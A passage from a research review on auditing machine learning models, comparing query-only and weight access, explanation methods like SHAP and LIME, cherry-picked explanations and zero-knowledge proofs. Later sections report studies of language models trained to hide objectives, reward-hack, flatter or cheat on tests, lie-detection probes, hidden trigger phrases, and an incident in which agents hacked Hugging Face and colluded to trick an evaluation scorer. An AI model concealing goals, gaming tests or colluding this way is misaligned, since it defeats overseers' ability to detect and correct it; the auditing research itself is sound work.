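On the Amazon data, Rule of Thumb also ranked the brand first, and often ranked "sold by Amazon" second. Rawal and colleagues present the second ranking as new evidence, hidden by the mimics, that Amazon favours products it sells itself. But two of the three regression mimics also ranked "sold by Amazon" second, and the most accurate mimic used only the brand. Amazon presumably sells most of its own-brand products itself, so the two features may partly carry the same information.

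Rule of Thumb is also a simple model that an auditor fits to recorded outputs, so it is a mimic, but it avoids having to explain a complicated mimic with SHAP or LIME. Its simpler versions have a single best solution, so two auditors with the same data and settings should get the same explanation. Their explanations could still differ if one chose different curves or hid features more often than the other.

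### Predictive and causal explanations

Rawal and colleagues are explicit that their method describes what predicts an output, not what causes it. The invented score shows the difference. If the two groups are the same size, each feature is hidden half of the time, and the auditor has complete arrest records, the linear version of Rule of Thumb gives these importances:

| What the observer learns | Change to the estimate |
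|---|---|
| Many arrests | +57 points |
| Few arrests | −38 points |
| Group A | +10 points |
| Group B | −10 points |

The starting estimate is 40%, the overall share of high scores. The group gets an importance of 10 points because it is useful to an observer who doesn't know about the arrests. Changing a person's group would not affect the score.

An auditor therefore can't conclude from a predictive explanation that the company uses group membership, and a person with a high score can't learn from it what would have lowered the score. The company can't use the explanation to fix the score either, because it can't delete an input it never had. But the explanation can show that a score treats groups differently. Rawal and colleagues argue that this is sometimes all the law requires, as in competition cases where a regulator doesn't have to prove a cause.

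The method can also include features that the model did not receive as inputs. When Rawal and colleagues used GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI language model, to select résumés for computing jobs, they added each candidate's race, gender and political orientation to the explanation. All three had negligible importance. For such features, low importance is easier to interpret than high importance, which could come from a correlated feature. But an additive formula could still miss bias that affects only people with a particular combination of traits, such as older women.

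### Image classifiers behind an interface

These methods need named features, which a photograph doesn't have. An auditor querying an image classifier also has to decide which images to send. *UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to search for these images using only the probabilities the classifier returns.

UNBOX starts with a short text description. An image generator draws it, and the classifier returns a probability for the class the auditor is interested in. One language model compares this probability with the recent average and suggests a change to the description, large if the probability is still low and small if it is nearly high enough. A second language model rewrites the description, and the process repeats. Finally, UNBOX lists the words from the descriptions that produced the highest probabilities.

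If the list for "arthritis" included "metal tag", the engineer would have reason to suspect that the model relies on the tags, even without having seen a tagged X-ray. Carnemolla and colleagues report that UNBOX performs competitively with methods that use a model's internals. But they tested it on everyday objects, birds and faces, which image generators draw well. A generator that can't draw a convincing knee X-ray would be little help to the engineer. UNBOX also depends on probabilities, so it would have little information to work with if the interface returned only the most likely class.

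### Two audits without an explanation method

Some of the best-known audits did not try to explain the model's predictions. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial score that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. They found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. If the score had ranked equally sick patients equally, the share of Black patients among those it selected automatically would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

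The score predicted the cost of a patient's care rather than the patient's health. Health systems spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so an accurate prediction of cost underestimated how much care Black patients needed. The fault was the choice to predict cost, but a feature attribution would probably have shown the score relying on past spending and diagnoses, which is sensible for predicting cost.

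Obermeyer and colleagues did not need to query the score, but they had much more than its recorded outputs. They also had patients' medical records from a large hospital, and they knew which inputs the score used and what it was meant to predict. Distill-and-Compare could have found the same problem only if the auditor had trained the outcome model on illness, because an outcome model trained on cost would have agreed with the score.

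Rotterdam used a model to score about 30,000 welfare recipients for fraud risk, and officials considered the scores when deciding whom to investigate. The city stopped using it in 2021 after criticism from external auditors. Lighthouse Reports (2023), a group of investigative journalists, then tested the model with the magazine *WIRED* by running profiles of different kinds of people through it and comparing the scores. Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes (2025) report that a non-Dutch mother with money problems was among the highest-risk profiles, and that her score was even higher if she was young and spoke little Dutch.

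These were intervention tests, which in principle require only queries, but the journalists also had the model file and the training data. They had made over 100 freedom-of-information requests in a dozen countries. According to The Markup's *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* (2023), Rotterdam was the only city to hand over its model file, after a year of negotiation. The city released the training data by accident, inside the source code of some charts.

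With the file, the journalists could run the model on their own computers as often as they liked, without the city seeing what they tested. The training data showed them which combinations of characteristics were realistic. An auditor with only an interface could have submitted the same profiles if she knew which inputs the model required, but she would have had to guess whether real people resembled them.

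## What access to a model's internals adds

The journalists who examined Rotterdam's welfare model had the model file, but they used it mainly to run invented profiles, which they could also have done through a query interface. An auditor negotiating with a company has to decide whether to insist on the weights or accept query access alone. Researchers disagree about how much an audit loses without the weights.

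### The dispute over query-only audits

Casper and colleagues (2024) argue that queries alone are not enough for a rigorous audit, and they list five limits of auditing this way. Cathy O'Neil, whose company audits algorithms from their inputs and outputs, responds to each one in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a post on her blog, mathbabe.

| Limit of query-only audits | O'Neil's reply |
|---|---|
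| A model has too many possible inputs to test, so auditors have to guess which ones matter | She uses all the historical data she can get, which shows how the system treated real people |
| Auditors can't study parts of the system separately, such as a filter on its outputs | An audit should establish whether something is going wrong, not where |
| A model can pass a test for discrimination and still have biased reasoning | The reasoning doesn't matter if the model consistently passes a battery of tests |
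| Methods that explain a model from its outputs are often unreliable | Explanations are almost always nonsense, so auditors should test for harm instead |
| Auditors learn little about how to fix a failure | Repair is an engineer's job, and an auditor who also did repairs would have a conflict of interest |

O'Neil's position suits the audits she describes. Obermeyer and colleagues found racial bias in a health-care score by comparing it with patients' illnesses, and knowing the score's formula would have added little. But her method relies on historical data from clients or regulators, which many outsiders can't get. Historical data can also hide a fault, as past X-rays would hide the knee network's reliance on the hospital tag.

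Casper and colleagues are more convincing about rare failures. Suppose someone has trained a language model to misbehave whenever it reads a particular five-word phrase. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words there are about 3 × 10²³ such phrases, so random queries have almost no chance of finding the right one. In an image model, gradients show how to change each pixel to push the model towards a failure. Gradients are harder to use on text, because a word can't change by a small amount, but an auditor with internal access can alter the activations directly. She can also train the model further on a few examples to see whether they bring back a harmful ability that the developer tried to remove.

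Internal access might also provide evidence that a fault is absent, whereas queries can only trigger a fault and so show that it exists. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that may adapt its answers to the user's politics. If no classifier could tell from the chatbot's activations whether a user was conservative or liberal, the chatbot could hardly be adapting to that difference. But an auditor can only try a limited number of classifiers, and a better one might detect the difference.

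Tests of an electrical grid model illustrate the disagreement about locating faults. In *Metamorphic testing of learned AC optimal power flow surrogates reveals representation dependence*, Peng and Nair (2026) used only queries to test GridSFM-Open, renumbering the connection points in its input. The grid was physically the same, but the predictions changed. Peng and Nair then read the source code and replaced the model's intermediate values in stages. In one test case, replacing the first group of values barely changed their measure of the discrepancy (from 30.48 to 30.47), but also replacing a second group cut it to 0.00005. They traced the problem to an indexing bug and three poor choices in how the software prepared its data, although they have not tested a repaired model. O'Neil would call the first part auditing and the second part engineering, but a developer debugging her own model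 needs both.

### Trading access for data and computing power

Goyal and colleagues measured how much access to a model's internals helps an auditor compared with more data and more computing power. For each of three audit tasks, they trained a small neural network, called a probe, to do the auditor's job. They varied what the probe could see, how many queries it had and how many parameters it contained. At the lowest level of access, the probe saw only the audited model's answer. Higher levels added the model's raw score or word probabilities, then its hidden layers, starting with the one nearest the output.

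| Task | Models audited | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate a fairness gap | 1,650 small classifiers | More queries and a larger probe |
| Detect a falsified response | 1,500 small classifiers | Access to internals |
| Detect a lie | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | The hidden layer nearest the output |

The fairness gap was the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups:

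gap = |average prediction for group 1 − average prediction for group 0|

A larger probe reduced the average error by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. With all but the smallest probes, more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10. More access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This is expected, because the gap is defined by the model's outputs alone, so seeing the hidden layers would not make up for sampling too few people. If an auditor gets yes-or-no answers for 50 people from each group, chance alone can easily move her estimate by 10 percentage points. With 5,000 people from each group, chance would typically move it by about one point.

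In the second task, a simulated developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input. The developer picked the most similar input to which the model had given the opposite answer with about the same confidence. Goyal and colleagues scored the probe by AUROC, the same measure as the AUC used for medical models. Here it measures how well the probe ranks falsified responses above honest ones.

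When the probe saw only the model's answers, its AUROC stayed at about 0.50, which is chance, however many queries or parameters it had, because a "yes" looks the same whichever input produced it. On average, adding the raw score raised the AUROC by 0.08, the last hidden layer by a further 0.06, the middle layer by almost nothing and the first layer by 0.05. The first layer is closest to the input, so it probably retains details that later layers discard. With all of these combined, the average was still only about 0.69. An auditor who had the weights on her own computer wouldn't need the probe, since she could run the query herself and compare the answers.

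For the third task, the language models judged whether statements were true, sometimes under instructions to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had such an instruction and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise judged correctly. The probe saw the question and the reply but not the instruction. Its AUROC depended on both access and the number of labeled transcripts:

| | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
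|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

The layer nearest the output added 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. A company that refused to reveal any hidden layers could therefore nearly make up for it by supplying 30 times as many transcripts. But someone has to know which transcripts contain lies, and outside a laboratory the auditor is usually trying to find that out.

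The detectors also did much worse on new kinds of lie. With full access and the most data, their average AUROC was 0.99 on the kind of lie used in training but 0.67 on others, such as denying knowledge to a user who has stated a harmful purpose. For one kind, in which a model's answer differs from the one it usually gives under similar pressure, the detectors for two of the language models did no better than chance. More training data often made the results on new lies slightly worse. The probes may partly have learned to recognise traces of the instruction to deceive, which most real lies would lack. An auditor who reported the 0.99 would badly mislead readers about how well she could detect lies in general.

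The study has other limits. Its small classifiers had only five inputs each, and the charts comparing resources show the best of 64 runs, so every combination looks somewhat better than it would in a typical run. Different probes might also get more from the same access. The results are still useful for negotiating access, because they show that an auditor measuring a fairness gap should ask for more queries before asking for the weights.

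### Weights or queries

Liu and Yang asked an AI auditor, GPT-6 Astra, to describe what each of a set of neural networks computed, given either the network's weights or only the ability to query it. They trained the networks on simulated patients with bleeding around the brain to predict death within a month. Most contained a planted relationship, such as a risk that rose only when two laboratory values were both high.

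Given the weights as text and no tools, it succeeded in all 12 attempts on networks with 353 weights. On networks with 3,457 weights, it found the two-value relationship in only one of three attempts. It reported that it could not do the calculations it had planned, and instead described the network's behaviour around a single typical patient.

Liu and Yang then let it run calculations. It found the planted relationship in all 39 attempts, on networks of up to 38,401 weights, and raised no false alarms in 21 attempts on networks without one. The results were equally good whether the calculator contained the weights or returned only predictions.

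The same was true when the auditor had to find a bias. Liu and Yang trained one network on records that missed many deaths among women farmers over 65, so that it underestimated their risk. GPT-6 Astra identified the group in all six attempts, three with the weights and three with predictions only. A simple search program that used only predictions also found the group, but put the age limit at 70 rather than 65. Liu and Yang had designed that program knowing what kind of group to look for.

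Being able to calculate therefore mattered far more than having the weights, but the conditions favoured queries. The networks had at most 20 inputs, their outputs changed smoothly, and the interface returned their true outputs for as many queries as the auditor wanted. Liu and Yang mention a similar study in which an AI without tools, limited to a few queries, did worse than one that read the weights. An auditor who pays for each query, or who suspects a hidden five-word trigger, can't rely on queries to cover the possible inputs.

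### Searching language models for a hidden objective

Auditors cannot rebuild a large language model or replace it with an interpretable one. Such models also produce fluent explanations of their own behaviour, but these explanations may be false.

In 2025 Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and conceal it, then asked four teams of auditors to find out what was wrong. The objective was a form of reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in the way training scores a model instead of doing what its developers want. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found it. Goyal and colleagues add that the team that could only query the model failed, while a team with access to the weights and training data succeeded.

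This result supports the argument by Casper and colleagues, but only one team was limited to queries, and it may have been less skilled or less lucky. The result also doesn't show how much access to the weights helped, as opposed to access to the training data.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) suggests that access to the training data mattered a good deal. In Anthropic's earlier auditing-game experiments, interpretability tools had worked by helping the auditor trace odd behaviour back to that data. The company therefore tested whether a new tool could reveal a model's hidden motive without the training data. The test used a version of its Claude Haiku 3.5 model with one hidden motive behind dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe.

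A natural language autoencoder uses two additional copies of the model. One learns to describe an activation in words, and the other learns to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Training rewards them when the reconstruction is close to the original, so the description has to carry information about the activation.

The auditor found the hidden motive 12% to 15% of the time with this tool and less than 3% of the time without it, even with other interpretability tools. Most attempts with the tool still failed. Anthropic warns that the tool's descriptions are sometimes false. One mentioned a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the text. An auditor can catch that mistake by reading the text, but can't check a description of a motive that way.

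### Comparing tools on 56 models

Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, a language model with public weights, because testing a tool on a single model gives only weak evidence about the tool. Each version has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests. They instilled each behaviour in two ways, through example conversations or through documents describing it, and combined each of these with two ways of training the model not to confess.

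An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It always had an ordinary chat interface, and at the end it could make ten guesses. A run succeeded if any of them was right. These are some of the overall success rates:

| Tool added to the chat interface | What it does | Success |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 35.5% |
| Text completion with a helper | A second model writes many openings, which the target continues as plain text outside the chat format | 58.0% |
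| User sampling with a helper | The target writes what a user might say next | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with a helper | The target has to continue an answer that begins with chosen words | 51.6% |
| Honesty steering | The investigator shifts the target's activations towards those of honest answers | 22.3% |

The three best tools need no access to the model's internals, but they do need more control over its input than an ordinary chat window offers. They also needed a helper to write openings for the investigator. When the investigator had to write its own, the tools did no better than chat alone, and in two thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the investigator never used it.

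Tools that use internals helped with some models. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained with documents and the weaker method against confession, but lowered it by three to four percentage points on models trained with the stronger method. With one tool, a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into a small number of active features and labels each one, the investigator found a bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs, up from 1 of 16 without it. With prefilling and a helper, the investigator found the same bias in 15 of 16 runs.

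Useful evidence often did not lead to a correct answer. One model cheated on programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. The autoencoder pointed to features about the format of programming tests, but the investigator asked general questions about coding and missed the fault. Honesty steering misled the investigator by making models admit to faults they did not have. A stronger investigator than Claude Haiku 4.5, which is far from the strongest model available now, might waste less of this evidence.

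### When the model's own explanation is false

Tools that examine a model's internals can look unnecessary when the model readily explains itself but be essential when it lies. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) controlled for this by training 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten named facts. Each model followed a hidden rule that used one to four of the facts. Some models learned to explain their rule honestly, some learned to give a false one, and some learned no explanation.

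An AI auditor saw ten decisions, sometimes with extra evidence, and had to predict the model's other decisions. The table shows its accuracy:

| Evidence | No explanation | Honest explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| With the model's stated reasons | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| With relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| With a sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |

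Relevance patching is a feature attribution method that uses the model's internals to score how much each fact mattered to its decision. It was the most useful internal tool, followed by plain gradients, but when the model was honest, asking it which facts mattered worked better. The other internal tools added nothing reliable. Zhong and colleagues found that those tools' scores mostly reflected which fact the model was reading, while gradient scores reflected whether the fact affected the decision.

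The auditor could not choose its ten cases. If it could have changed one fact at a time, as in an intervention test, it might well have found the relevant facts without access to the model's internals.

Some of the negative results may also come from the way researchers make test models. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 80 of the *Pando* models and found that training had damaged their general abilities. Their score for ordinary conversation had fallen to 86% of the original model's. Wang and colleagues retrained the models to follow the same rules with less damage. The logit lens, an internal tool that translates intermediate activations into likely next words, tended to improve most on the models whose general abilities recovered most.

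Training a model to have a planted behaviour can also leave obvious traces in its activations, making the behaviour unrealistically easy to find. Success rates on planted faults may therefore be higher or lower than those an auditor would achieve on a commercial model.

### Behaviour that nobody planted

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, did not plant faults. They ran language models on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real users, and had an AI look for unexpected behaviour, then edit the prompts to find the cause. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. When the AI renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in 1 of 30.

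A second AI had to predict which edits would change the behaviour. It could read the conversation, and in some trials it could also use a sparse autoencoder, a natural language autoencoder or an activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. None of these tools improved its predictions. The result was the same with models from two other companies.

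The tools' descriptions usually included both the feature that the edit would change and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. The natural language autoencoder's descriptions included the causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered. Karvonen helped invent activation oracles, and the other researchers work at Anthropic, which developed natural language autoencoders, so they had little reason to want this result. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a November review of the field, cites work by Karvonen and colleagues for a similar conclusion, that current tools such as activation oracles give AI investigators no clear gain.

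Reading activations might still help an auditor discover an unknown motive by suggesting what to test, which is a different task from predicting the effect of a given edit. An auditor with query access also doesn't need to predict that effect, because she can make the edit and observe the result.

Tools that learn to read activations can develop faults. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes models that had learned never to say a certain word. A general activation oracle could still recover the word from their activations, but an oracle trained further on such a model could learn not to report it. Before trusting a negative result from an oracle, an auditor should check that the oracle can detect something she knows is there.

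### What outside auditors can demand

OpenAI invited in the three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the company asked for the analysis and limited it to events from 7 to 13 July. SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* states that the report covers agent activity over a longer period, from 26 June to 13 July.

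The researchers came from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them access and about $400,000 of the computing credits they used. They could not query the main model, which OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes as an internal prototype not meant for release. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their findings. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the text notes it.

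Despite these limits, the investigators learned a good deal about motives from the agents' message board, where much of the discussion was about tricking the program that scored the agents' test. Casper and colleagues use the term "outside-the-box" access for access to such material, as well as to source code, documentation and the developer's own test results. These records can be more useful than the weights for investigating a past incident.

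Goyal and colleagues explain that California's law on frontier AI did not require the break-in to be reported because the law defines critical safety incidents narrowly, focusing on death, injury and catastrophic risk.

Most deep access depends on contracts. Brundage and colleagues report that developers usually negotiate separate terms with each auditor and that the public rarely sees these terms. They also report that developers can strongly influence what an assessment covers, when it happens and whether anyone publishes it.

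In the EU, the AI Act gives regulators and appointed bodies the right to examine training data and trained models, but a journalist who suspects a fault can't use that right to demand a model's weights. The Digital Services Act requires large online platforms to be transparent about systems such as ranking algorithms, and Goyal and colleagues cite it among recent laws that require audits or related assessments.

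Companies often object that access would expose trade secrets. Casper and colleagues reply that an auditor can study a model's internals without taking a copy. A company can run the auditor's analyses on its own servers and return the results, or let the auditor work in a secure room under a confidentiality agreement. As an example of on-site inspection, they cite the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors to visit nuclear facilities. Remote access is cheaper, but designing an interface that permits most analyses without letting anyone reconstruct the model is an open problem.

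Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of the most advanced AI companies. They place the best current practice at the first level, where auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly judge a particular system. The second level requires auditors to see more non-public information and examine the company as a whole. An auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the fourth level. Brundage and colleagues consider the third and fourth levels not yet feasible.

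## When the audited company supplies the explanation

Auditors can't yet rule out deception by the companies they audit, so they have to ask who produced each piece of evidence and what they wanted. This matters particularly for explanations, because a bank that refuses someone a loan may choose the explanation method and its settings, look at the results, and show the applicant or the regulator only one.

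### Cooperative and adversarial settings

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative settings, in which everyone wants the most informative explanation, from adversarial ones, in which the giver and the receiver have opposed interests. Debugging is cooperative because nobody gains if the engineer with the knee network gets a misleading relevance map. She is also free to try another method.

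American lenders must often give a rejected loan applicant specific reasons for the decision. The setting is adversarial because she may want to use those reasons to show that the lender discriminated against her, while the lender would prefer reasons she can't contest. Bordt and colleagues point out that people who deal with each other repeatedly have an incentive to be truthful, because a person caught lying loses the other's trust. That incentive is weak when the applicant gets a single explanation and goes elsewhere.

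Whether the setting is cooperative depends on the people involved as well as the model. A vendor's engineers may use heatmaps cooperatively for years. If a hospital's auditor then asks the vendor why its product missed a diagnosis, the same heatmaps become evidence from an interested party.

### One refusal and two defensible explanations

Bordt and colleagues argue that a company can influence an explanation without falsifying anything. It can choose the explanation method and its settings, such as LIME's kernel width, and it can choose among models that are about equally accurate. For methods such as SHAP, it can also choose the reference data, which is the group of people the method compares the applicant with.

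An invented example shows how much the reference data can matter. A bank calculates

score = income in thousands − 20 if the applicant lives in the East district

and lends to anyone who scores at least 30. An applicant from the East earns 35,000, so she scores 15 and the bank refuses her. For a simple sum like this, SHAP takes what each feature contributed to her score and subtracts its average contribution in the reference group. Suppose a quarter of all applicants live in the East, and that the average income is 45,000 both there and overall.

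| Reference group | Average score | Due to income | Due to district | Her score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 40 | −10 | −15 | 15 |
| Applicants from the East | 25 | −10 | 0 | 15 |

Both calculations are correct. She lost most points because of her district when compared with all applicants, but lost points only because of her income when compared with her neighbours. The bank could defend the comparison with her neighbours as like with like, and would have good reason to prefer it if it feared a discrimination claim.

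The bank could also give the applicant a counterfactual explanation, which names a change that would have reversed the decision. She would have got the loan if she had earned 15,000 more, or if she had lived in another district on her present income. The bank can choose which of these to tell her.

The model's behaviour is clear, even though its attributions are ambiguous. Changing only the district raises her score to 35 and reverses the decision, whichever reference group the bank chooses. An auditor with query access could discover this with one intervention test, but the applicant has only the explanation.

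Bordt and colleagues also found many explanations to choose from in real data. In a dataset of German credit records, each person had more than 100 counterfactual explanations. Fewer than half of the explanations that worked for one type of model also worked for another type that had made the same decision. On diabetes data, a linear model and a random forest agreed on 94% of their predictions, but their SHAP explanations could differ even when their predictions matched.

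Disagreement between two methods doesn't prove that either is wrong, because they may measure different things. Bordt and colleagues accept this, but it doesn't help the applicant, because no agreed standard determines what the bank has to measure and the bank can pick the method that suits it.

### Detecting a selective choice

*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) studies whether an auditor could catch a company cherry-picking its explanations. It calls an explanation cherry-picked if another available explanation ranks higher under the company's own selection rule.

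Researchers used census records and a random forest, and generated ten counterfactual explanations for each person by running a search with ten random seeds. They imagined a provider who avoided any explanation that changed a person's sex, relationship or marital status. When the provider claimed to choose the explanation closest to the person's real data, an auditor who reran the provider's code could see that this was often false. When the provider claimed to choose the explanation that changed the fewest features, the first ten cases looked consistent with the claim, and the auditor had to check 100 cases to find eight that contradicted it.

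The auditor's task was even harder without the provider's seeds. Hinns and colleagues compared 100 pairs of runs, in which one run could change any feature and the other could not change the sensitive ones. In 25 pairs, the restricted run changed fewer features on average, which made its explanations look better by that measure. Ordinary variation between seeds can therefore hide a deliberate choice to exclude sensitive features from an auditor who relies on quality scores.

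The auditor would do better to search for explanations the provider didn't supply. If changing only a person's sex often reverses the decision, she has found the problem, however well the provider's explanations score. But she needs access to the model to do this.

Hinns and colleagues recommend limiting the company's choices in advance. Regulators and industries could agree on the method, the selection rule, the random seeds and how much computing the search may use. Even then, an auditor who reproduces an explanation learns only that the stated procedure can generate it, and can't tell how many other procedures the company tried first.

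### Checking explanations against decisions

Suppose many applicants pool the decisions and explanations they received to check whether the explanations match the model. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) analyzes how many cases they would need. In the paper's setting, the auditor sees a random sample of cases and cannot request others.

They treat an explanation as a region of similar cases together with a simple rule that should predict the model's decisions there. For example, a bank might tell someone that, among applicants like her, it refuses those who earn less than 50,000. The auditor can look for other applicants in that region and count how often the rule gets their decisions wrong:

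local loss = share of cases in the region where the rule and the model disagree

The auditor sets a limit γ, such as 10%, and tries to estimate the share of explanations whose local loss reaches it. The difficulty depends mainly on λ, the share of all cases that fall in the smallest region. If a region contains one applicant in 1,000, a sample of 1,000 will contain about one person from it, which is too few to test the explanation for that region.

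The lower bound makes this precise. If ε is the larger of the errors the auditor will tolerate in the limit and in her estimate, and she has fewer cases than about

c₀ / (ε × λ^(1 − c₁ε))

where c₀ and c₁ are constants, then for some model and some set of explanations she will get the wrong answer at least a third of the time. This holds however cleverly she analyses the data. The upper bound gives a number of cases that is always enough. Leaving out constants and logarithms, and using the same ε for both errors, it is

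1/ε² + 1/(λ γ² ε²)

When ε is small, both bounds grow roughly in proportion to 1/λ, so halving the size of the regions about doubles the number of cases an auditor needs.

Regions tend to shrink quickly as the number of features grows. If an explanation covers people in the middle half of the population on every feature, and the features are independent, each extra feature halves the share of the population in the region. With 100 people in the region, the auditor could measure a disagreement of 10% with a typical error of three percentage points.

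| Features | Share of people in the region | Cases needed to expect 100 in the region |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 4 | 400 |
| 10 | about 1 in 1,000 | about 100,000 |
| 20 | about 1 in a million | about 105 million |
| 30 | about 1 in a billion | about 107 billion |

Real features are often correlated, which leaves more people in the region than the table suggests. But the problem can also be worse. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct data on three nested spheres, where the model gives one answer on the middle sphere and the other answer on the inner and outer ones. A linear rule can follow such a curved boundary only over a tiny patch. For a point on the outer sphere, the rule is either wrong for at least a sixth of its region or covers a share of the data no larger than

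3^(1 − d)

where d is the number of features. With 20 features, that is less than one case in a billion.

These results are about worst cases, so they don't show that every set of explanations is impossible to check. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg think that Anchors, which looks for large regions where the model's answer rarely changes, can give checkable explanations for tables with few features. SHAP doesn't fit their framework because it doesn't define a region. LIME explanations and heatmaps usually come without a stated region, so the auditor would have to assume one.

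The company also has an incentive to make the regions small. A rule that covers only the applicant herself is always right, and nobody can learn anything from it about other decisions.

A good match also doesn't show that the explanation is candid. In the invented example, the bank could tell the applicant that it refuses people in the East who earn less than 50,000. This rule has no errors, and she could check it against every applicant in her district without discovering that people elsewhere need only 30,000.

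### When the auditor runs the method

An auditor with query access can calculate the explanations herself. Bordt and colleagues go further and advise her to ignore the company's explanations and test its decisions directly, for instance by comparing error rates across groups. They accept that some of her tests may resemble explanation methods, but the important difference is that she designs and runs them.

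Much of this argument no longer applies when an auditor chooses the method, the settings and the reference data, because she has no reason to hide a fault. But she has no agreed truth to check her choices against, so a company could dispute her reference group, much as Amazon could have disputed The Markup's choice of mimic. She should therefore declare her choices in advance and show that the finding holds under several of them. An intervention test avoids this dispute because it needs no reference group.

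The company still decides which model the auditor examines. If several models are equally accurate, the company may have picked one whose explanations look better, and the auditor has no simple way to show that this was improper.

An explanation can be uninformative even when the company is honest. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions on other cases that the prediction alone would have allowed. They prove that an exactly calculated SHAP explanation is never informative about a decision tree if the tree could have any depth. A tree with enough branches can produce the given attributions for one applicant and still make any predictions for any finite sample of other people. Collecting more explanations doesn't help, as long as the number is finite. SHAP becomes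 informative once the auditor knows a limit on the tree's depth, so a company could make its explanations more useful by disclosing one.

This standard is demanding because it counts only what an auditor can rule out with certainty. An attribution might still give the auditor reason to think a fault is more likely, but Günther and colleagues leave that kind of evidence to future work. They also think explanations can be a useful heuristic for debugging.

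### Choosing the queries and checking the answers

An auditor who chooses her own queries also doesn't have to wait for suitable cases to turn up in a sample. To check a rule for applicants like the one from the East, she can invent 100 of them and request the model's decision on each, however many features the model has. Some of these applicants may be unlike any real person, so she should base them on real records where she can.

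The auditor has to trust the company's answers. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025) warn in *ExpProof* that a company with a confidential model can use one model for its decisions and another for its explanations, swap models for particular inputs, or change the model after the audit. The auditor may not be able to detect this from the answers alone, as Goyal and colleagues found in their experiment on falsified responses.

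The auditor can check whether she gets the same answers as ordinary users by submitting real applicants' details through the audit interface and comparing the results with the decisions those applicants received. If the company gave her a different answer in 5% of cases, chosen at random, 60 comparisons would have about a 95% chance of including at least one mismatch. If it did so in only 0.1% of cases, she would need about 3,000 comparisons for the same chance.

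A mismatch doesn't prove cheating, since the bank may have updated its model or used a fact missing from the applicant's copy of her details. Matching answers show only that the audited model agreed with the real one on those cases at that time, and the bank could switch models the following week. The comparison also checks only the decisions, so the explanations could still come from a different model.

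### Cryptographic proof of an explanation

*ExpProof* describes a way for a bank to prove that it calculated an explanation correctly without revealing its model:

1. Before it receives any applications, the bank publishes a cryptographic commitment to its model's weights. This works like a sealed envelope. Nobody can read the weights from it, but the bank can't exchange them for others later. The general design of the model is public, and the settings for LIME are either public or part of the commitment.
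2. The applicant sends her details and a random number. The bank adds a secret random number that it committed to earlier, and uses the sum to draw LIME's samples. Neither of them can therefore pick a convenient set of samples.
3. The bank returns the decision, the LIME explanation and a zero-knowledge proof. The proof shows that the bank obtained the explanation from the committed model by the agreed method, and reveals nothing else about the weights.
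4. The applicant's computer checks the proof.

Part of the calculation is easier to check than to repeat. LIME has to find the linear model with the smallest error, but the proof only has to show that the bank's solution is close enough to the best possible one.

Yadav and colleagues tested the system on three datasets with 14 to 23 features, using 300 samples for each explanation. With neural networks and standard LIME, the bank's server took up to about 1.5 minutes to produce a proof. Checking it took at most about 0.12 seconds, and the proof was no larger than about 13 kilobytes. At that speed, a bank that refused 1,000 people a day would need about 25 hours on one such server to produce each day's proofs, but it could divide the work among several machines.

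A variant of LIME first finds a nearby point where the decision changes, then explains the model there. This can be more useful for an applicant far from the threshold, because standard LIME's samples might all be refusals. Each proof for this variant took almost five minutes.

The networks were tiny, however, with two layers of 16 units and only a few hundred weights. The proof has to cover the model's answer for every sample, so it would take far more computation for a network like the engineer's, which has millions of weights.

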